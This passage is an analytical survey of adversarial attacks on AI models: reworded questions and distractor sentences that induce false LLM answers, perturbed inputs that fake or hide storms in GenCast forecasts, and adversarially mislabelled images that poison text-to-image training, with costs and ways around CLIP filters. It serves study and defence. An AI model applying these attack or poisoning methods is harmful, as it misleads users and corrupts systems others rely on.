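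The researchers also compared SECA with GCG, on 218 questions and the three models that fitted into their computers' memory. Within 30 tries, GCG succeeded on 6.3% of questions for Llama-3-3B, 9.9% for Llama-3-8B and 0.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates are far below SECA's (80.3%, 81.2% and 36.9%) and even below those for the original questions (48.2%, 63.5% and 10.2%). Liang and colleagues explain that GCG starts by adding a meaningless string to the question, which makes the chosen wrong letter much less likely, and that 300 steps of optimisation did not make up for this. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how effective gradient-chosen text can be, especially as Yao and colleagues succeeded with similar swaps on older models. It is better evidence that GCG changes a question's meaning, since the checker found that 96–98% of GCG's questions were no longer equivalent to the original.

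### How reliable the checker is

Two human annotators assessed the same rewordings as the checker. The checker never rejected a rewording that they considered equivalent. But of those it accepted, one annotator considered only 77% equivalent and the other only 68%. Liang and colleagues regard this as reasonably strong agreement and report that their final questions contain almost no errors of meaning. However, they measured those errors with the same checker that they used to select the questions.

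An imperfect checker matters more in a search than in a survey. A rewording that accidentally changes the correct answer may well make the chosen wrong letter more probable, so if the checker misses it, the search is likely to keep it. Meaning can also drift over many rounds. One search began with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ended with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?", which drops "wild" and adds "historical".

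If only 68% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-Mini used questions equivalent to the originals, the attack's success rate within 30 tries would fall from 28% to 19%, still well above the 1% for the original questions. The true rate could be even lower if the search tends to select questions that the checker wrongly accepts as equivalent.

### Answers that contradict a supplied text

Many companies have their chatbot answer from supplied documents so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. An answer that those documents don't support is called an intrinsic hallucination. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) tested whether rewording a question can cause such answers. The attacker could change only the question, not the documents.

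The researchers adapted SECA for five commercial models so that it needs only black-box access. This version uses a language model to score each answer, instead of using the probability of a wrong letter, and keeps the equivalent rewording that produces the worst answer. The target models ran without random sampling to rule out chance variation between tries. The table gives the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful.

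| Model | Financial documents (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Deliberately false texts (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The right-hand column has the highest rates but is the least relevant to false output. FaithEval's texts deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model fails if it ignores the text and gives the true answer. The other two columns are better evidence, because a model that contradicts an accurate document is usually wrong.

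Some successful attacks made the model decline to answer or hedge rather than state something false. For the adapted SECA, this happened in 22.7% of successful attacks, while 28.7% led to invalid reasoning and 10.7% to unsupported content (an answer could fall into several categories). On five open models, the researchers used a version that searched for questions likely to produce the reply "Unable to answer". In that test, 56.4% of SECA's successes involved declining or hedging.

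Another attack on the open models, SRA, kept the original question and added at most three tokens. It often did better than rewording, with a success rate of up to 81.5%. GCG, a gradient-based attack that Sharma and colleagues restricted to replacements with a similar meaning, never exceeded 27.3%, which suggests that gradients aren't always the best way to find effective small edits.

The samples are small. The researchers state that they used 100 examples per collection, but all 45 accuracy figures for the commercial models are even percentages, which suggests they used 50. Each question would then count for two percentage points. Two people checked 150 of the automatic judgements and agreed well with them on hallucination and somewhat less well on equivalence.

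Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. SECA in its original form depends on a model writing the letter of its answer first, so its success rates may not hold for models that reason first. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are not estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

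### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

An attacker can also leave the question intact and add irrelevant words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes an early version. The researchers identified words that had too much influence on a question-answering model, such as "not" and "same", and built phrases from them that added no content. Four such phrases together reduced the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made from words with little influence reduced it only to 27.1%, which rules out the extra length as the main cause.

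*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, a method of searching for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any mathematics problem. It uses a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, as a stand-in for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o suggested additions to each problem and revised them up to 20 times, while another model checked V3's answers. The additions made V3 answer incorrectly on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, and 114 of those altered problems also led R1 to a wrong answer.

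The researchers then checked the 114 by hand. Only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 genuine errors, fewer than half of the apparent successes. From this material they chose three sentences that could follow any problem:

- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
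- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tested the three sentences on 225 further problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without an added sentence and 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

The apparent tripling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack had three tries per problem. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each try and the tries are independent, three tries without any added sentence would produce at least one error in 4.4% of cases (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Both figures nearly match the rates that Rajeev and colleagues attribute to the attack. A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three ordinary tries would probably produce fewer errors than this calculation predicts.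 But the combined figures alone can't establish that the added sentences raised the error rate.

The results for each sentence are a fairer test. R1 made 1.7 times as many errors with the savings advice and 2.0 times as many with the suggested answer. The sentence about cats apparently had no effect on R1 (a ratio of 1.0), although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. On the smaller model, it raised errors by about a quarter. These ratios are also based on few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

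The added sentences more than doubled the length of R1's answer in 16.2% of cases. The extra length raises the cost of running the model but is not itself false output.

### Typing errors and stray formatting in medical questions

Patients' messages can contain typing errors even when no attacker is involved. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how such errors affect medical advice from four models: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 messages about cancer treatment and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways that had no bearing on the medical problem. Some changes affected only the characters, such as typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters. Others changed the tone or the patient's stated gender.

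Another language model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to care for themselves at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other treatment. Advice can differ even when a patient sends the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured this variation and subtracted it. The table shows the remaining difference in self-care advice, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly advised self-care |
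|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The second column is more worrying because these patients needed more care than the model recommended. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a tester checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

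In a separate test with 1,333 medical cases, including simulated conversations between a patient and a model, the changes reduced diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender had effects of similar size. This might mean the models are sensitive to almost any alteration, but the way the researchers prepared the altered cases could also have contributed.

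The changes to the messages, such as typing errors, were fixed in advance rather than chosen for the harm they caused, so they are closer to random noise than to adversarial noise. An attacker who tried many versions of each message and kept the most harmful one would probably find larger effects.

### Invented details

Some tests plant a false detail in a medical question, such as a disease or device that doesn't exist, and record whether the model accepts it. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Answers to those 45 questions are easy to score because any substantive description of the invented thing is unsupported.

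A prompt that includes an invented disease is a boundary case because the input itself is false. A SECA attack leaves the question's correct answer unchanged, but the right response to an invented disease is to point out that it doesn't exist. The planted detail also breaks SECA's rule against adding information. Such tests measure whether a model challenges false premises, and their results should stay separate from those for adversarial noise. The question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" falls between these two kinds of test because it suggests a false answer without asserting it.

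### Attack or ordinary unreliability?

A sceptic could object that SECA isn't an attack, because an honest user might ask the same reworded questions, and a model that answers them wrongly is simply unreliable. There is also usually no obvious victim. An altered photograph can mislead someone who finds it online, but people normally write their own questions and have no reason to deceive themselves.

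The second part of the objection holds for private conversations but not everywhere. On X, an attacker can ask Grok a question in public, and other people read the answer. Websites and apps offer ready-made questions for users to click on. In both cases, someone other than the person being misled chooses the wording.

The errors are not just random variation between tries. GPT-4o-Mini gave a false answer to fewer than 1% of the original questions on a single try and to 18% of the reworded ones. Random variation is a stronger explanation for the two Llama 3 models, because over 30 tries the original wording produced false answers more than half as often as the reworded questions did.

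The errors could still be a normal reaction to rewording in general. Liang and colleagues compared SECA's questions with the originals and with GCG's, but not with equivalent rewordings chosen at random, which would serve as a control as random noise does for images. If random rewordings caused almost as many errors as SECA's, ordinary users would regularly run into these errors, and an attacker could cause few additional ones. If they caused far fewer, most of the danger would come from questions worded by someone other than the user.

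## Altered measurements that produce false weather forecasts

GenCast, a generative model from Google, turns millions of numbers into weather forecasts for the whole planet. Nobody reads through those numbers first, as a person could with a question to a chatbot. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) added small computed changes to GenCast's input and made it predict storms, heat and downpours that it otherwise would not have. They also made real disasters disappear from its forecasts.

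### From measurements to a forecast

GenCast has learned how the atmosphere tends to develop from records of past weather, whereas traditional forecasting systems simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. It represents the weather as values on a global grid. The version that Imgrund and colleagues attacked has 65,160 grid points, one degree apart, and more than five million values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at different heights. GenCast takes two successive states of this grid and predicts the state 12 hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds.

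Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites rarely measure exactly at the grid points. Data assimilation is the process that combines their measurements into one consistent state. It also uses a short forecast from earlier data, called the background, and gives more weight to whichever source has the smaller expected error. Suppose the background temperature at a grid point is 18 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite measures 20 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. Assimilation looks for the temperature T that minimises

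(T − 18)²/1² + (T − 20)²/2²

The result is 18.4 °C. If an attacker raises the satellite's value by 1 degree, the result rises by only 0.2 degrees. Real systems do this calculation for all the values together.

Nearly a hundred satellites supply about 90% of the data used in weather forecasts. Their operators include the United States, European countries, China, India and Japan. An attacker could break into a satellite, its ground station or its transmissions, and a government could falsify the data from its own satellite.

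### Why 40 random steps get in the attacker's way

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It forecasts 12 hours at a time. Each time, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two previous weather states, until a realistic weather map remains. A different random start gives a somewhat different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The ensemble's spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

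The randomness and the number of steps make an attack harder. To compute the gradient of a two-day forecast, the attacker would have to work backwards through 4 × 40 = 160 runs of the network, which takes too much computation to be practical. Changes to the measurements that work with one random start may also fail with another.

Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM for image generators and DP-Attacker for robots, picked one noise level at random and had the model remove all the noise in a single step. The input can change the forecast a great deal while the map is still mostly noise, but it hardly matters once little noise is left, because the forecast is almost settled by then. An attacker who samples one level at a time therefore gets erratic gradients.

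Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose two noise levels per round, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the less noisy half, and removed the noise in two jumps. This reduced the number of runs from 160 to eight. They repeated the calculation 50 times with new levels and new random noise, so the changes to the measurements had to work on average, much as attackers on speech recognition average over many echoes. With a single level, the attack had 59% of its full effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

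The attacker also has to express the goal as a number. To fake a storm in London, for example, the attacker can maximise the lowest forecast wind speed among the grid points in the area, so that the forecast shows strong wind everywhere in it.

### Hiding the changes in measurement error

Assimilated weather data always contain errors, and the attacker tries to stay within them. Instead of capping each value separately, the noise budget here limits the average and the spread of the changes to each variable, such as temperature at a certain height, over the whole globe. The changes must average zero and their standard deviation must not exceed ε. After each step, the attack enforces this with the projection

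Π(δ) = (δ − μ) · min(ε, σ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the current changes δ. Subtracting μ removes any overall warming or cooling, and the fraction shrinks the changes if they have become too large.

The researchers based their cap on a single satellite. About 100 satellites contribute data, so they assumed that one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. To be cautious, they allowed the noise to increase by only 0.25%. They measured this increase against the background error, which they estimated by comparing GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with the states that data assimilation later produced.

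In the experiments by Imgrund and colleagues, the attack could change every variable at every grid point, and the researchers varied the size of the changes, not their number. The percentages are easy to misread because the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, as if the rest stayed the same.

Even the size is ambiguous. The paper defines the cap as an increase in noise of 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. Read literally, this could mean that the attacker's noise is 1/400 as large as the natural error. More probably it means that the total noise grows by 0.25%. Independent errors combine by their squares, so if the attacker's noise is r times as large as the natural error, the total grows by a factor of √(1 + r²). For growth of 0.25%, r has to be about 0.07:

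√(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack and reported the original budget as 0.07 "in normalized units", which fits this reading. The attacker's noise at the cap would then be about 7% as large as the natural error, which is still small but 28 times the literal figure.

A limit on the global spread also allows larger changes in one place. If an attacker concentrated all the changes to one variable on 100 of the 65,160 grid points, each change could be about 25 times the limit, or 1.8 times the typical natural error. Checking the data region by region might reveal changes that a global check would miss.

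### Fabricated storms, heat and rain

For the main test, Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, from mid-sized cities such as Leipzig to Los Angeles. For each, they picked a random time in 2022, altered the weather states from two days earlier, and took the median of five GenCast forecasts.

Ueyama and colleagues counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the normal value for the date by more than a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they took the largest departure in each year at each grid point, found the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged it over the globe. They also describe such events as the top 1% of measurements, but their threshold is much higher, closer to a departure that an average place sees once in a century. For rain, it corresponds to about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours.

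| Variable | Increase in noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change in the forecast at the cap (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The wind figure is a 12-hour average, comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. An attacker would probably not want the full effect, since any forecaster would question a sudden 25-degree rise in a city's temperature. The middle column matters more because it shows how much noise is needed to produce a forecast that is alarming but possible.

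The study did not test random noise of the same size, but the results for the two older attacks partly make up for this. With the same budgets, neither AdvDM nor DP-Attacker reached the thresholds for wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker reached the one for temperature. The effect must therefore depend on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. Attacks on places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but the average there still stayed below the cap.

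### Hidden disasters

A false alarm wastes money and reduces trust, but a missing warning can lead to deaths. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide three historical disasters from the forecast by altering the data from two and a half days before each one peaked. Without the attack, GenCast predicted all three correctly.

Cyclone Amphan brought floods to India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The attack removed all the heavy rain from the forecast for the target region. Instead, the storm was forecast to drop its rain over the sea and weaken before it reached land, which is a believable course for a cyclone.

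The attack also removed the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast, even outside the part of Europe it targeted. But the altered forecast had temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would look suspicious in summer. The researchers had minimised the temperature, and they suggest an attacker could aim for a normal value instead.

An attack on GenCast's forecast of Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005, lowered the predicted wind at the real landfall site and raised it at another. The whole storm moved in the forecast, including its centre of low pressure, although the attack targeted only wind. GenCast has learned how wind and pressure are related, so it produced a pressure pattern that matched the false storm track.

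These three cases were selected, but Ueyama and colleagues tested a version of the attack more broadly, on all 219 extreme rain events over land in 2022 that GenCast could predict. The attack reduced the predicted rain in the target regions by 95% on average and brought every extreme grid point below the threshold. It altered only temperature and wind, but it also only had to change the forecast for the next 12 hours. It took 14 seconds per event.

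### Could a weather service detect the changes?

Weather services already reject measurements that are far from the expected value or inconsistent with nearby measurements. These checks are meant to catch faulty instruments, and Imgrund and colleagues consider them too coarse to detect changes this small. They therefore calculated how well an ideal statistical test would detect them. The test adds up the squared errors across the whole grid and raises an alarm if the total is higher than natural noise would explain. It assumes that the defender knows the exact amount of natural noise.

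The test detected only 3.07% of attacks just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The older attacks needed so much noise that the test detected more than 95% of them, except for DP-Attacker on temperature (46%).

These low rates depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts, which the paper does not specify. With five million independent values, the measured variance fluctuates by about 0.063% by chance (√(2/5,000,000)). An attack that increases the noise by 0.08% raises the variance by 0.16%, about 2.5 times that fluctuation. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 80% of such attacks. A service that checks a new state every 12 hours would then have about 37 false alarms a year, which is inconvenient but not unreasonable. The published rates suggest a far stricter limit on false alarms.

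The main obstacle is that the test requires the defender to know the natural noise exactly. An error of 0.08% in that figure would hide the attack or cause constant alarms, and natural noise changes with the weather and the instruments in use. The conclusion that this test would fail in practice is therefore sound, but more because nobody could run the test as described than because of the 3%.

Checking whether the data make physical sense looks more promising. Imgrund and colleagues did not require their changes to obey physical laws, and Ueyama and colleagues found signs of this. The changes were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. Rain vanished from the target region without increasing nearby, while the pattern of extreme rain elsewhere changed considerably, scoring between 0.47 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 means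 no change. Froelich and Engelke (*Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, 2026) likewise found that standard attacks on GraphCast, another Google model, could steer tropical cyclones but produced unrealistically blurred temperature and wind fields.

An attacker could adapt to such checks, perhaps with a method that Ueyama and colleagues developed to explore whether small interventions in the real atmosphere could prevent floods. It guides GenCast's denoising steps so that the altered state stays closer to weather that GenCast would normally generate. At its strongest setting, it reduced forecast rain by 85%, with smaller changes than the original attack and a score of about 0.96 for the rest of the world. Nobody has tested it against a defence.

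### From the grid to a real satellite

Imgrund and colleagues altered the grid after data assimilation, not a satellite's measurements, so they have not demonstrated the claim on their poster about the study that a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the forecast. Satellites measure radiation, from which assimilation infers temperature and humidity. A real attacker would have to find false radiation readings that, after being combined with other data, leave the right pattern in millions of values, including winds at many heights. The cap limits the size of that pattern but doesn't guarantee that one satellite could produce it.

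The researchers reply that newer models may soon make forecasts directly from measurements, which would let an attacker compute the gradient for each measurement. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is already working on such a system. It would remove the obstacle of assimilation, but the attacker would still control only one satellite's readings instead of the whole grid, so attacks might succeed less often.

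It is more realistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because developers of weather models usually publish the weights. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), for example, used downloadable versions of GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Keeping the weights secret would help, because an attacker who had to test changes on the real system would get only one attempt per forecast. At one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take 500 days.

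Secrecy would not provide complete protection, however, because noise computed for one model can partly work on another. When Ueyama and colleagues applied the changes computed for GenCast to GraphCast's input, GraphCast's predicted rainfall still decreased by 48%. Google trained both models on the same historical data set, so the effect could be weaker on a less similar model.

Timing adds two more difficulties. The attacker has to prepare the changes before the latest measurements exist, so must work from a forecast of them. Imgrund and colleagues mention this but do not measure how much it weakens the attack. Weather services also issue new forecasts regularly, so to keep a hurricane hidden for two days, the attacker would have to falsify each new set of data. The data falsified earlier might make this easier, since each background forecast builds on earlier data.

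### Is the model wrong, or is the weather just sensitive?

Small differences in today's atmosphere can lead to quite different weather days later, so a good model should react to some small changes in its input. Meteorologists use this sensitivity. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), for instance, computes optimal changes to GraphCast's input to study how predictable the weather is.

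Feeding the altered grid to a physics-based model would help distinguish between the two explanations. If that model also predicted the false storm, the weather itself would be sensitive to the changes. If it didn't, the attack would be exploiting a weakness in GenCast. Ueyama and colleagues leave this test to future work and warn that it is difficult to set up, because physically unbalanced changes may die away quickly in such a model. The partial transfer to GraphCast suggests that at least some of the effect is specific to GenCast.

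### Later attacks and the response from forecasters

Other groups have tried to make the changes more local. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, split the data into coarse and fine patterns in space and time and limited the changes to each separately. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an older model, and restricted the changes to chosen variables and regions. Altering only temperature was enough to make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. They note that FourCastNet's developers had added random noise to its input and found that the average forecast hardly changed, so here too a random-noise test had missed the weakness.

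The closest thing to a reply from weather services is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF by the technology company Eviden, which two ECMWF specialists reviewed. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) accept that the attack on GenCast is possible in principle. They know of no such attack outside research and expect one would take great expertise and sustained effort, but they don't rule out that a state might tamper with its own satellites.

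Mahendran and colleagues doubt that training on adversarial examples would help. An image classifier should give the same answer for a photograph with and without noise, so its developers can teach it to ignore small changes. But a weather model that learned to ignore small changes would miss storms that depend on them. The researchers put more trust in protecting the data at its source, and also recommend monitoring, combining several models, and hiring experts to attack the system before others do.

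They also consider attacks on physics-based systems infeasible because of the computation required. This may be too optimistic. As they explain elsewhere in the paper, such systems have long used adjoint models, which trace how a forecast depends on its input and so provide much the same information as a gradient. AI models mainly make the calculation easier and less computationally intensive.

Running a physics-based system alongside the AI model is still a useful safeguard, because noise computed for one may not work on the other. Imgrund and colleagues object that a service that checks only extreme forecasts would never notice a storm that the noise had hidden, but a service could compare every forecast instead. Their other objection is harder to answer. When the two systems disagree, the AI model may be right, since it sometimes predicts extreme events earlier. A disagreement is therefore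 a reason to check the data more closely, but not proof of an attack.

Imgrund and colleagues informed GenCast's developers and recommend that weather services delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. ECMWF now regularly uses its own AI system, AIFS. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites an ECMWF newsletter article announcing that the ensemble version had become operational. AIFS differs from GenCast, so the percentages for GenCast do not apply to it. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), strong random noise in the input severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast, while two other models, Aurora and SFNO, largely filtered it out. This test with random noise does not show how much adversarial noise AIFS could withstand.

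## False captions that corrupt the training of image generators

In the attacks described so far, the model that receives the noise also produces the false output, usually within seconds or minutes. An attacker can instead alter pictures that a developer will later use to train an image generator, which makes pictures from written prompts. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack from beginning to end. In these tests, the generator drew the wrong thing from unaltered prompts.

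### From a web picture to a wrong drawing

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Developers used to take the captions from the text attached to pictures on web pages, which is often vague or wrong. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its generator DALL-E 3 improved considerably when a vision-language model wrote the captions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 popular generators released up to October 2024 and found information about the training captions for ten. Of those ten, all eight from DALL-E 3 onward used captions written by a model, and six of the eight used a captioning model with public weights.

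Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw statues when users ask for cats. The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker adds noise to photographs of statues so that a captioning model will describe them as cats, and puts them online.
2. A developer collects the photographs. The captioning model describes each statue as a cat, and the false pair enters the training set.
3. The generator learns from these pairs that the word "cat" goes with the appearance of a statue.

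The second step is the hardest for the attacker to control, but it can be cheap. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain controls which pictures later users of the list download from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to attack one list of 400 million pictures. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 of those pictures (0.00025%) made a newly trained CLIP model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

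An attacker could also upload a picture of a statue with the caption "cat" and no noise. This used to work, but a captioning model now replaces the false caption with a correct one. If the picture contains adversarial noise, however, the captioning model writes a false caption itself.

Wu and colleagues used embedding matching to compute the noise for three open captioning models (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM), with a budget of 16/255. They counted a picture as mislabelled only if the caption named the cat, didn't name the statue, and was closer in meaning to a photograph of a cat than to the original. The attack succeeded on 71–73% of pictures from one collection and 89–93% from another. Success rates differed little between the three models, and asking for a longer or more careful caption had almost no effect.

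### How many altered pictures it takes

The researchers then trained generators on the false pairs. In the main test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open generator, on 12,500 pairs and tried to corrupt 25 concepts at once. A separate model classified the resulting images, and the table shows the share in which it did not recognise the requested concept.

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | Wrong drawings |
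|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

These rates are for an untargeted attack, since any unrecognisable drawing counts as a success. Wu and colleagues observed that the drawings often showed exactly what the attacker wanted, but don't report how often.

Although each of the 25 concepts had only 125 mislabelled pictures, together they made up a quarter of the training set. That much bad data might have made the generator worse at everything. However, a later test used only four concepts, presumably about 4% of the data, and 94% of the drawings were still wrong, so the large total is probably not the main cause of the errors. The researchers also trained an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. With 500 mislabelled pictures per concept, or 0.1% of the data, 97% of its drawings were wrong.

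Commercial training sets are hundreds of times larger than those in these tests and contain far more correctly captioned pictures of cats. An attacker would probably need more altered pictures for a common concept, and might do better with a rare one. All the concepts tested were among the 100 most frequent in their collection, so the tests don't show how few altered pictures a rare concept would need.

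The same false pairs also corrupted two larger generators: 94% of SDXL's images and 99% of FLUX's were wrong. This is expected, because the noise is only needed to produce the false caption. Unaltered pictures with false captions did about as much damage to both models.

### Captioning services with secret weights

Noise computed for one captioning model caused false captions in others less than 1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues computed noise on eight public image encoders together, it caused false captions for 73% of pictures in LLaVA, 81% in BLIP-3 and 19% in CogVLM. It also worked on the commercial captioning services of Microsoft (42%) and Google (45%).

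The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "over 73%" for the commercial services, but this figure describes the last step of the attack. The researchers selected pictures that had already fooled a service and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Afterwards, 82% of the images it generated were wrong when the pictures had fooled Microsoft's service, and 73% when they had fooled Google's.

An attacker can make the same selection, because anyone can buy captions from these services. At a 45% success rate, an attacker needs about 278 attempts to get 125 working pictures. With five queries per picture, this costs about two dollars at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 captions. The attack is also hard to detect because it uses few queries, while existing detectors look for thousands of similar requests.

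It isn't known whether any major image generator is trained on captions written by these two services. The survey found that Google used an in-house captioning model for its generator. Microsoft told the researchers in reply that their work had no security impact.

### What a developer can do

A developer can compress or blur each picture before captioning it and pair the caption with the original picture, so the generator still learns from sharp images. The table shows how often CogVLM mislabelled pictures after such processing. For the adaptive attack, the researchers designed the noise to survive JPEG compression.

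| Processing before captioning | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% |

Noise computed on the eight encoders survived all three kinds of processing on 70–83% of pictures, although the attacker hadn't prepared for them.

A developer can also filter the finished pairs of pictures and captions. Wu and colleagues set each filter so that it wrongly discarded 5% of good pairs. Checking picture quality removed 6% of the false pairs, and checking caption quality removed only 1%, since the false captions are fluent and detailed. A filter that used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its caption removed every false pair. But CLIP also has an image encoder, and when the attacker computed the noise to mislead that encoder as well, the filter removed only 6%.

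Two defences that need more computation did better. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean pictures, reduced mislabelling by the adaptive attack to 1.7%. But it also blurred real detail, and the captions got so much worse that a developer applying the usual quality threshold would have discarded over a quarter of the training set. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on the researchers' graphics processor, or about 45 seconds per picture.

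The other defence has three models caption each picture and then chooses one caption. When the developer always chose the caption that CLIP rated highest, 99% of the altered pictures got a false caption, because the attacker had optimised for CLIP. Choosing more randomly reduced this to 38%, about what one would expect if the noise misled only one of the three models, but 60% of the drawings were still wrong.

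### Glaze and Nightshade

The University of Chicago group behind this study had already published two tools that artists use to protect their work with adversarial noise. Anyone can fine-tune an open generator on about 20 of an artist's works, in under 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics processor, and then generate new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that makes such copies fail.

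Their simplified account of training also explains how the tools differ from adversarial mislabelling. Training adjusts the generator G so that

G(s) ≈ Φ(x)

where s is the caption, x is the picture and Φ is the generator's own image encoder, whose output the researchers call features. Adversarial mislabelling makes s false: the picture shows a statue and the caption says "cat". Glaze and its successor Nightshade leave the caption true and change Φ(x). Glaze shifts the features of an artwork towards those of another style, so the generator learns the wrong style for that artist. Nightshade makes a picture of one thing, with a correct caption, have the features of something else.

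Nightshade's noise must suit the generator's encoder, and Wu and colleagues expect it to have little effect on generators with a different encoder. Noise that causes false captions has to suit only the captioning model, and can then affect every generator whose developer uses that model to caption training images.

In its developers' tests, Glaze disrupted more than 92% of attempts to imitate an artist's style, and more than 85% when the imitator used countermeasures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 100 altered pictures in the training data could corrupt how an image generator depicts a concept. The damage spread to related concepts and persisted after further training on clean pictures.

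### Removing the noise

Other researchers soon found ways to remove the noise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues used simple methods such as enlarging the picture with an AI upscaler. They concluded from a user study that imitators could easily bypass all existing protections. Glaze's developers changed the tool in response.

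Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented the LightShed attack at a security conference (*LightShed*, 2025). Anyone can download the protection tools, so an attacker can run one on many pictures to obtain pairs with and without noise. A neural network learns from these pairs to ignore the content of a picture and reconstruct only the noise (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025). If the reconstruction contains enough of a pattern, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the noise. This works because the tools produce regular, recognisable patterns. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged none of the untreated ones.

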